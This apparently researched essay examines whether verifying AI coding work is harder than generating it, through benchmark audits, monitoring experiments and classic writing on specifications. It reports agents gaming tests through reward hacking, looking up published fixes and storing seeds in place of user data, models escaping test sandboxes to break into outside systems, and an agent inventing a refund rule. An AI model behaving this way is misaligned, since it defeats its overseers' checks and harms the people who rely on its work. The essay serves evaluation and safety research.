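Some of those patches may still be wrong, since weaker tests pass more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

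### Tests that accept bad patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined tests that accept wrong patches. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about one in five) of the 11,041 patches from leading agents that the SWE-bench Verified tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

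In one task, an agent had to change how a program passes a password to a database tool. The tool accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The old test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a critic could call the new test too strict for requiring the conversion. Whether a test is too weak or too strict can depend on what a reader thinks the task description implies.

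Other researchers have found even more weak tests. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites findings that 77 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have at least one wrong patch that passes, and that 29.6 percent of patches counted as successful behave differently from the original fix. Some of those differing patches may still be acceptable, because a bug can have more than one valid fix.

The two kinds of error partly cancel in an agent's total score. The stronger tests lowered the leading agents' scores by about 15 percentage points on average, while counting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise them by 7 to 12 points. The total may therefore still give a rough idea of how good coding agents are. The errors don't cancel in training, because the model learns something false about a task from each wrong verdict.

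### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An audit assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a review in which five engineers examined each suspect task found 249.

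Auditors disagree about whether tests are more often too lenient or too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that overly lenient tests were the most frequent fault. One task asks for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. OpenAI's human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted audit did so in 4.1 percent. The difference may depend partly on which attempts auditors examine. An audit of failed attempts will mostly find tests that are too strict, because a wrong patch that passes doesn't show up as a failure.

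In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89, together two thirds of the total. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading setup, such as running unrelated tests that could fail by chance. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions didn't state, and 34 had tests that missed part of the required change.

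The benchmark looked much easier after it was repaired, with the best agent solving 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test checked for the name "Sample", but agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". No agent passed until someone added a sentence to the instructions about removing ".app". All five systems tested then passed, so the missing sentence, not a limit on the agents' ability, had caused the earlier failures.

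Tests that people write for grading seem to be better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) reports an audit of the tests in three benchmarks, in which a language model scored their quality and people reviewed the results. The audit kept 461 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (63 percent) and 110 of the 113 in DeepSWE (97 percent), which uses newly written tasks instead of ones taken from a project's history. Much of the unfaithfulness in the older benchmarks may therefore come from reusing checks written for another purpose. Reusing them saves the work of writing a checker, but someone then has to audit them.

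### The Qwen team's claim

*The Verification Horizon*, published by the Qwen Team in June 2026, argues that checking has become the harder part, and bases this argument on three requirements for a checker used in training. Scalability means that the checker can run on the huge number of attempts that training needs. Faithfulness means how much of the user's intent it reflects, and robustness means whether its verdicts hold up when candidates are unusual or a model is training against it. A checker would need both faithfulness and robustness in these senses to be right about every candidate it meets.

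The team argues that most checkers meet only two of the three requirements. Test suites are quick to run and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Language-model judges are also quick to run and can account for more of the user's intent, but models learn to exploit them during training. For example, when a judge assigned rewards by reading code and looking at screenshots of web pages, the models in training learned to write longer and longer code. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow.

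In the team's main experiment, a model called Qwen-Turbo learned to fix software by reinforcement learning, with tests as the checker. A second version trained with an added monitor, which read the record of each attempt and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as searching for the published fix. Attempts that triggered it lost reward. Between stages of training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts and added newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

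| | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained with the monitor passed fewer tests overall but solved many more tasks without a detected shortcut. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of clean solutions fell, as in the example of the gap that takes over.

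The 0.56 percent figure probably understates the remaining hacking. The monitor that shaped the training also classified the attempts as hacked or clean, so a shortcut it missed would count as a clean solution. A clean attempt can also contain an ordinary error that the tests miss.

The experiment supports the claim that a fixed checker loses value as a model trains against it, but it gives much less support to the claim that checking has become harder than generating. The monitor only had to detect when an agent had looked up an answer, which didn't require the ability to fix any of the programs, and one list of warning signs served for thousands of tasks. If checking a solution were as hard as producing one, such a simple addition shouldn't have helped so much. Copying is also a special weakness of tasks taken from public history, since a new problem has no published fix to find.

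The team's results on larger projects fit its claim better. An AI evaluator inspected up to four versions of a complete program, each written from a description, and tried to choose the best. When the evaluator was Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model the team tried, its choice agreed with the project's original tests 70.4 percent of the time. With a weaker model, three revisions of the instructions raised agreement from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but a fourth, with more detailed rules, lowered it to 59.6. Even here, the team did not measure whether evaluating the programs took more effort than writing them.

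### Looking for contradictions before the agent starts

A monitor catches an agent that is already cheating, while Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard looks for contradictions between a task's description and its tests before any agent begins. One language model reads the description and the code, without seeing the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third matches each test to the corresponding case in the specification. Lean then checks whether a program that follows the specification would fail a test.

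In one task, the specification requires a function to write years with four digits by adding zeros on the left, so year 1 becomes "0001". The altered test requires "001", and a Lean proof shows that no program can satisfy both the specification and the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with tests altered to contradict the description. Claude Fable 5 detected the most contradictions, 72.8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the most in Lean, 51.1 percent. In the other detected cases, the system ran the specification and found that it disagreed with a test. The two models also flagged 4 and 6 percent of the original tasks. These were counted as false alarms, but some may be justified, since the original tests have faults too.

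The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common contradictions are. About two thirds of Claude Fable 5's warnings would be right if one task in ten contained a contradiction, but about one in six would be right if one task in a hundred did.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, asking the model directly whether the tests contradict the description detected 60.2 percent of conflicts, compared with 57.0 percent for SpecGuard, and raised fewer false alarms. But the direct question wrongly reported no conflict in the other 39.8 percent of cases, while SpecGuard did so in 8.1 percent and called 34.9 percent inconclusive. An inconclusive result is much more useful than a wrong all-clear to someone deciding whether to let an agent start.

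An inconclusive result is sometimes correct. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions, so a specification based on the description can't settle what the result should be. SpecGuard found nine of 22 real contradictions from the code-sharing site GitHub, proved eight of those, and marked twelve as inconclusive.

A Lean proof shows only that the translated description contradicts the translated tests. An expert examined 60 of the proofs, 15 from each of four models, and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. The 52 included all 30 from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. One unfaithful proof concerned a test that required an error message. The specification had no way to represent errors, so the connecting code reported a failure without comparing anything. The task did contain a contradiction, but the proof was unrelated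 to it.

The researchers also traced 99 wrong verdicts to their sources. The connection between specification and tests caused 69 percent of them, the specification 20 percent, and the translation of the tests 8 percent. None came from Lean's proof checking. When the system also received the original tests, which showed what had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of proved contradictions rose from 51.1 to 67.0 percent.

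Writing the specification seems much less of an obstacle for short, self-contained problems. On another set of 187 such problems, the system proved 180 of its specifications equivalent to ones written by people, a far better result than the models achieved on VeriContest. SpecGuard's main task is also easier than writing a faithful checker, because a single disagreement establishes a contradiction, while a faithful checker must get every case right.

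### Keeping the specification fixed

Training a model against a proof tool removes the risk that a program passes only because the tests left out an input, but it creates another risk if the model can edit the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a model can make a proof easier by requiring less of the output, excluding difficult inputs, or assuming what it was supposed to prove. This concern is realistic because models that write their own specifications often leave out requirements.

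Ma and colleagues therefore gave the model a specification and rejected any submission that changed it. They also searched for unproved assumptions, and set the scores so that cheating never paid:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| complete proof, specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| nothing submitted | −1.5 |
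| proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

With this training, a model wrote both a program and a valid proof for 93.5 percent of held-out problems on DafnyBench, a collection of formally specified programs, up from 66.1 percent. On SWE-Proof, which pairs SWE-bench tasks with formal models of the required behaviour, the share rose from 56.3 to 100 percent.

The check that prevented tampering is very simple. It only compares the returned specification with the original and doesn't test whether the original was faithful. When the agent also had to repair the real software in SWE-Proof, its patches passed the project's hidden tests on 72.5 percent of the tasks. The proof covered only a small model of the software, so it didn't guarantee a working repair.

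### Repairing a checker in use

People who build checkers can reply that the first version doesn't have to be faithful, because they can repair each flaw as it appears. The Qwen Team updated its monitor this way. Before publishing their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders and fixed the weaknesses they found. They also built many of the graders from existing material, such as the official test suites of programming languages, so that fewer gaps would need repair.

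Regular audits can catch an exploit early. In the example of the agent that exploits a gap once in 1,000 attempts, suppose that in each round a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen attempts that passed. The chance that at least one of them used the gap is 39 percent before training starts and 92 percent after one round, when the exploit still makes up only half a percent of all attempts. The reviewer has to recognise the exploit, but doesn't have to predict it. Reading failed attempts wouldn't reveal it, because attempts that exploit the gap pass the checker.

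Stronger generators can also help find flaws in a checker. Dan and colleagues had capable agents attempt every task, then examined the failures. They found 39 suspect tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed, because some faults show up only when a test rejects a reasonable solution.

Repair still takes work, and some of it is the work of solving the task. The team's 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the audits had flagged. Before accepting a corrected instruction, the team had a second engineer solve the task from the new text alone. A repair can also replace one error with another. Wu and colleagues found that additional tests can catch wrong patches but also reject valid ones. Loosening tests carries the opposite risk. When Aggarwal and Hu forced a model to loosen sound tests, patches passed that the original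 tests had rejected.

A flaw in a checker is easier to repair if it is found before a model trains on the checker's verdicts. If a benchmark wrongly accepts a patch, researchers can correct the test and grade the stored patch again. But if a model has trained on the faulty verdicts, correcting the test doesn't remove what the model learned, and its developers may have to go back to an earlier version and repeat the training. Biyani and Dvijotham cite evidence that reward hacking learned in training can spread to other misconduct, including interference with safety mechanisms, so the damage may extend beyond the tasks with bad tests.

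Correcting a checker comes too late when a single false acceptance does irreversible harm. If a company installs the patch that removed the security protection, attackers may steal its customers' data before anyone corrects the test. The corrected test will then protect only later versions of the software.

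## Tasks whose success depends on the open world

Repairing a checker requires knowing what counts as a right answer. The rules define that for a sudoku or a formal theorem. But whether software in use, a customer refund or a public policy succeeds depends on surroundings that nobody has fully described and that keep changing. The strong thesis is most plausible for tasks like these.

### The two-gap framework

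Krentsel and colleagues analyse the problem using six symbols. Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves data (values) under names (keys) and returns it on request.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | intent | the store keeps whatever its users give it |
| R | requirements, the recorded part of the intent | a read returns the last value written, and the store is fast |
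| M | model of the environment | the assumed hardware, failures and test data |
| W | the real world | the customers' actual data and machines |
| P | the program | the store itself |
| E | the evaluator, a checker that judges P against R under M | tests of correctness and speed |

The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write a new key-value store for each combination of hardware, workload and required properties. The researchers chose key-value stores partly because checking one seemed simple. After about 12 rounds without progress, the agents' store ran about six times faster and still passed the correctness tests. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles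 reads. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small starting number, or seed, so the agents' code stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read.

One of the paper's sample specifications has 250 million values of 100 bytes each and a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. The values would take up 25 gigabytes, but their 16-byte seeds take up only 4. Storing seeds can't work for arbitrary data, because there are only $2^{128}$ possible seeds and $2^{800}$ possible values, so almost no values have a seed that would reproduce them.

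Krentsel and colleagues blame both R, which did not require the store to preserve arbitrary data, and M, which contained only predictable data. The fault in R is debatable, because the sample requirements already include the rule that a read must return the last value written, and the seed program breaks that rule when a customer saves a photograph. On that reading, only M was at fault. Liu and colleagues recommend test values with hidden randomness, which would force a program to store the data whether or not that requirement was written down.

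Another shortcut was a cheat only under some conditions, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether those conditions hold. Stores normally use a hash function to spread keys across memory. On a record of traffic from Meta, the agent left it out and used each key directly as a position in memory, which worked because the keys were whole numbers with few gaps. With text keys, the store would have returned wrong data. Liu and colleagues note that if a customer's keys will always be whole numbers with few gaps, the specification can include that condition, which makes the shortcut a legitimate design.

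The finished process included an auditing agent that looked for cheats and added tests against them. On all 18 specifications, the process still produced stores that passed the tests and ran faster than the best existing store, at a median cost of $63 each.

### What a proof leaves open

Suppose M and W are sets of conditions in which the program might run, and R and I are sets of acceptable behaviour. If P(w) is what the program does under condition w, a proof of correctness establishes that

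$$P(w)\in R \quad\text{for every } w\in M$$

The customer wants to know that

$$P(w)\in I \quad\text{for every } w\in W$$

The second statement follows from the first if M includes every condition in W and R permits only behaviour in I. Neither assumption involves P, so no proof about the program can establish them. If M contained only the benchmark's predictable values, someone could prove that the seed program always returns the right value.

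A proof closes what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where E accepts a program that violates R under M, for example because the tests skipped a case. They also accept that people can close the other two gaps when the task has strict bounds. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, and one formula gives the right output for each. The formula covers only the arithmetic, so checking whether the chip overheats needs separate requirements and a separate model.

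They argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open and changing world. People don't put all of their intent into words, and they discover more of it when they see results. To judge every possible run in advance, they would need a list of every relevant condition, which would itself be a perfect M. Reasoning within M can't reveal what M leaves out. The same problem applies to a larger model or a simulator learned from data.

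This argument is about certification, and a gap may be small even if nobody can certify that it is closed. The program's author also works from R and M, so the gaps are a problem for the program as well as the checker. But an experienced engineer would save the customers' data without being told to. A generator with sensible habits avoids many failures that nobody has listed, while the checker's author has to rule them out for generators without those habits.

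### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription*, John McCarthy describes a difficulty he met in trying to express common sense in logic. A rule for when someone can cross a river in a rowboat has to require that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of conditions gets, anyone can think of another. He called this the qualification problem.

Liu and colleagues gave their agents a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The first workable store filled all 8 before receiving any requests, and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. After they added a line about this to the specification, the agents left about 15 percent free.

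McCarthy's longer example, in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The usual formal version records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. A solution has 11 crossings, and checking each one takes a little subtraction. McCarthy was interested in how people get from the story to the formal version.

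John McCarthy, discussing the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle, imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, then using a helicopter, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When the solver hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. A checker built from the puzzle's literal text would wrongly accept the helicopter and have no grounds for accepting the boat.

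McCarthy proposed circumscription as a remedy. The reasoner assumes that the only things that can stop the boat from working are those whose existence follows from the known facts. A checker can then use the short rule that a boat works unless something prevents it, without listing everything that might. This helps the optimists' case because it removes most of the writing. However, a new fact, such as a leak, can overturn the checker's verdict. Puzzle solvers can rely on the convention that nothing unmentioned matters, but McCarthy would treat the same assumption as a guess when someone has to cross a real river.

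### Models and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up reflections from it. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the moon's reflection. A program acts on a simplified model of the world, and its specification uses the same model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, which Smith would call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The designers' model did not include the moon's reflection, so the specification and the proof would have omitted it too. Smith adds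 that there was no theory of how well a model fits the world. This problem is largely absent in mathematics, because mathematics studies models and abstract structures themselves.

Smith also objected, on practical grounds, that people could prove things only about programs of up to several hundred lines. The proof about the seL4 kernel shows that this limit is long out of date, but his argument about models doesn't depend on a program's length.

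Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers should state requirements, divided the problem in a way that shows where the missing knowledge belongs. A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment. A specification, S, is narrower. According to Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, it tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. Domain knowledge, K, is what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The requirement must follow from the other two:

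$$K,\,S\vdash R$$

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. It can be applied to the warning system at Thule:

- R: the alarm sounds if and only if missiles are approaching.
- K: approaching missiles produce a certain radar echo, and nothing else does.
- S: the machine sounds the alarm if and only if the radar receives that echo.

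R follows from K and S, but K was false. A programmer could have met S without knowing any astronomy, and a checker could have compared the program with S without it too. Seeing that S won't achieve R requires knowing about the moon. This supports the critics' view that much of a checker's knowledge goes into its specification. But whoever designs the warning system needs the same knowledge to choose S, so the formula doesn't show that checking takes more knowledge than solving.

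Formal terms also depend on informal descriptions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions taken from Zave and Jackson, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. A proof tool can reason about the term "missile echo" but can't determine whether a particular signal is a missile echo.

### Incomplete contracts

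Economists and legal scholars study a similar problem in agreements between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) observes that human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. It compares an incomplete contract to an AI system's reward function, which may differ from what people value.

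Leaving a clause out of a contract can be sensible. Suppose a clause would cost $200 to draft and would prevent a $50,000 loss that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring. The clause would save $5 on average, so it isn't worth writing. But if the other party searches for whatever the contract fails to forbid, and the search raises the chance of the loss to even 1 percent, the clause would save $500 on average and be worth writing.

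Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that fills such gaps as people do, by relating an incomplete contract to the structure that surrounds and supports it. For example, a new employee whose instructions don't cover an unusual refund can consider what the company's other rules imply, or ask a colleague. The generator would fill some of the gaps itself, so the checker's author wouldn't have to write everything down. This helps only if the generator tries to achieve the purpose of its instructions.

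### Refrigerators, refunds and policies

In the open world, solving a task and writing a faithful checker for it need partly different knowledge:

| Task | Only the solver needs to know | Only the checker needs to know | Both need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a refrigerator | how to design and build one | the flaws of designs this maker would never use | what the buyer will care about |
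| Handling a refund | how to operate the payment system | which frauds look like valid claims handled by other people | the company's policy and what happened to the order |
| Proposing a long-term policy | how to draft and administer it | the likely effects of policies this proposer would never suggest | what causes what, and whose interests count |

Smith used a refrigerator to make much the same point four decades before the debate between Wentworth and Christiano. He imagines a contract precise enough that the customer would be happy with anything that met it. The appliance must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. The customer would also want it to be solid and quiet, not to weigh a ton, and not to throw out projectiles when the door opens. The contract can also be too strict. A good refrigerator will break the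 temperature rule if someone runs a toaster inside it, so the contract would have to define proper use too.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* adds the buyer's own long-term values to the problem. He remarks that even a formal proof that a certain refrigerator is best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. A commenter replied that an evaluation function would make the choice easy, and explained that the difficulty differs from that of counting the solutions of a logical formula, which a correct but slow program can do. Nobody can write even a slow program that correctly finds the best refrigerator, because nobody has defined "best".

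That supports the critics on how hard the function is to write. But a shopper without the function is just as unsure which refrigerator is truly best, so in this example choosing is as hard as checking. Another commenter argued that hidden flaws count against the optimists only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws, which is clearly not the case for most buyers. How common such flaws are remains a matter of opinion. One participant had mostly found unexpected good points when reading about popular products, and another thought that testing the claim would require deep research into many of them.

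Some parts of a refund request are easy to check. An agent that wants to refund a customer can attach the order number, the delivery record and the relevant line of company policy for a reviewer to look up. But records can't show whether the returned box contains the product, so a faithful checker would need someone to open it. The company can do without a faithful checker and review only the largest refunds. If it pays 10,000 refunds a month, reviewing each for two minutes takes about 333 hours. If only 20 exceed $1,000, reviewing those for ten minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes and can prevent the most expensive mistakes.

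Such a limit is a partial checker and has predictable gaps. Fifty refunds of $90 to the same address would all pass, even though anyone who saw them together would be suspicious. An agent might also invent a rule, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests, an example given by Krentsel and colleagues. Reviewing payments wouldn't catch this, because the customers who were wrongly refused received no payment.

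For long-term policies, checking can be much harder than proposing. Suppose a government offers free preschool, hoping the children will earn more as adults. Anyone can suggest this in a minute. Judging it in advance requires predicting how preschool affects education and work over 25 years or more, and what would have happened without it. Reliably proposing good policies requires the same predictions, but someone who needs only one might get lucky or copy a policy that has worked elsewhere.

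People may also disagree about what counts as success. Smith describes a chain that starts with a public that wants peace and passes through a president, a defence department and several engineers. It ends with a technician who writes a program to tell two volts from four. Smith asks whose intent the program has to meet. If taxpayers and parents want different things from preschool, a checker can be faithful to one group's intent but not the other's.

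### Checking by outcome

An optimist can reply that nobody has to predict the result of a candidate, because people can carry it out and see what happens. A driver who has arrived in London doesn't need a map to confirm it, and a buyer can see that the milk is cold. Smith gives the example of a factory robot that forms a picture of a wheel on a conveyor belt and reaches for it. Its sensors then show whether it has gripped the wheel, which is evidence of how good the picture was.

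This is a serious objection to the strong thesis, because a check on the outcome may take one sentence to write and contain none of the knowledge needed to succeed. In the first section's formula, the work of writing the checker (W) becomes small, but the work of each run (r) becomes large because it means carrying out the candidate. Any damage a bad candidate does also happens before anyone rejects it.

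Software companies limit the damage from faults by releasing a program in stages. Krentsel and colleagues recommend trying it first on recorded traffic, then alongside the old version without affecting users, then on a small group of users, and finally on everyone. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and a new version fails on one in 10,000. Giving the new version 1 percent of the traffic for a day produces about ten failures, enough to reveal the problem, while a full release would produce about 1,000. If the fault affects only one request in 10 million, the same trial has about a 1 percent chance of triggering it.

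Some outcomes also take too long to appear. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists ideas that seemed good but turned out badly after huge development efforts, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. In some cases the bad outcome took decades to appear. The results of preschool aren't known until the children grow up, and by then the government will have made many more decisions without them.

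Other effects go unnoticed even when they happen quickly, and an outcome can serve as a check only if somebody is looking for it. In the same discussion, Wentworth gives the example of a desk and screen that make a person hold their neck at an awkward angle. The person adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later and may never connect it with the desk.

It can also be hard to tell what caused an outcome. If people who went to free preschool earn more at thirty, the reason might be preschool or a stronger economy. To find out, the government could offer places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. But if preschool raises earnings by 3 percent, and individual earnings typically differ from the average by 60 percent, a standard rule of thumb implies that the study would need about 6,400 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. When a project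 happens only once, like the product with a hundred makers in Wentworth's other example, there is no comparison group.

Checking by outcome works worst when failure would cause irreversible harm. Smith wrote about the American plan for a computer-controlled missile defence, which nobody could test in a real nuclear war. He argued that simulation could not replace such a test, because it checks the program against a model of the world without checking whether the model is accurate.

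Two recent cases described by Krentsel and colleagues show how rare such failures can be in testing. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a test of hacking skills escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In both cases the test environment was isolated in M but not in W. At the rate Anthropic found, 1,000 trial runs would have about a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 141,000 runs.

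Krentsel and colleagues therefore suggest that when nobody is available to settle an open question, an agent should take only actions it can undo, and that anything irreversible should need a person's approval. Outcome checks are then used only where mistakes can be undone. Even there, a good outcome shows only that the work has succeeded under the conditions so far. They give the example of a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it.

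### Recognition without a stated rule

The optimists also reply that people can often recognise a bad result without being able to state the rule it breaks. The reviewer who found the random-number generator is an example. Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on that project, admit that they had not thought to write down that a store must store its users' data, but the problem was obvious once someone saw the code.

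This shows that a person can usefully check a result without writing a checker. But the reviewer looked only because a sixfold gain was surprising. The reviewer might have missed a cheat that made the store 10 percent faster, and no reviewer can read everything that agents produce.

People also find it easier to judge small worked examples than formal specifications. It is much easier to see that 2, 2 is the wrong output for a pair of lists than to see that a logical formula allows an empty list. In the TiCoder study that Lahiri describes, developers who judged small worked examples made fewer mistakes and reported less mental effort. Experts who labelled formal specifications did less well. An automated check found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that they had missed.

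Someone can recognize that a solution is wrong without knowing what would be better. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a customer who has only a vague idea of what an app should do and asks a programmer to build it. After a long discussion, the customer can tell that the proposed app is wrong, but may still not know what to ask for. If the programmer is honest and skilled, the two can work it out together. If not, the customer depends on the programmer to point out problems the customer doesn't know to look for.

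Krentsel and colleagues object to building an automatic checker by training a model on a person's judgments, because many different rules fit the same judgments. Suppose a manager has approved thousands of refunds, all under $100 and all with a receipt. "Approve anything with a receipt" fits every decision, and so does "approve anything with a receipt under $500". The two rules give different answers for a $2,000 refund, and the manager's record doesn't show which is right. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the agent should notice that the case is unlike earlier ones and ask the manager, who then has to make one decision instead of foreseeing every kind of refund.

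### Rubrics and agreement between graders

A rubric is a compromise between a rule and a personal judgment. It lists what good work should contain, often with points for each item, and a person or a language model decides how far the work meets each one. A rubric for a reply to an angry customer might give two points for answering the complaint, one for a correct refund amount and one for a polite tone. The rubric's author doesn't have to define politeness, because the grader can recognise it.

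The rubric can still omit something important. For example, a reply that promises a refund the company never pays could get full marks. Adding items doesn't always help. The Qwen Team found that more detailed rules made its AI evaluator agree less often with the original tests. Careful human grading is slow, even when the graders have official solutions, as they did in *Hard2Verify*.

People often judge a rubric by how often two graders agree. If each gives the right pass-or-fail verdict 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 75 percent of the work. Under the same assumption, if they agree on 70 percent, each is right about 82 percent of the time. But graders who use the same rubric may all miss whatever it leaves out, in which case their mistakes are not independent and they could agree every time and still be wrong.

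Krentsel and colleagues make the same objection to adding more AI reviewers. Additional reviewers may catch ordinary mistakes, but if they all work from the same requirements and the same model of the environment, they provide no new evidence that either is right. Ten graders who examine refunds one at a time would all approve the fifty payments to a single address. If a bank reported the account for fraud, the company would have information that none of the ten graders had.
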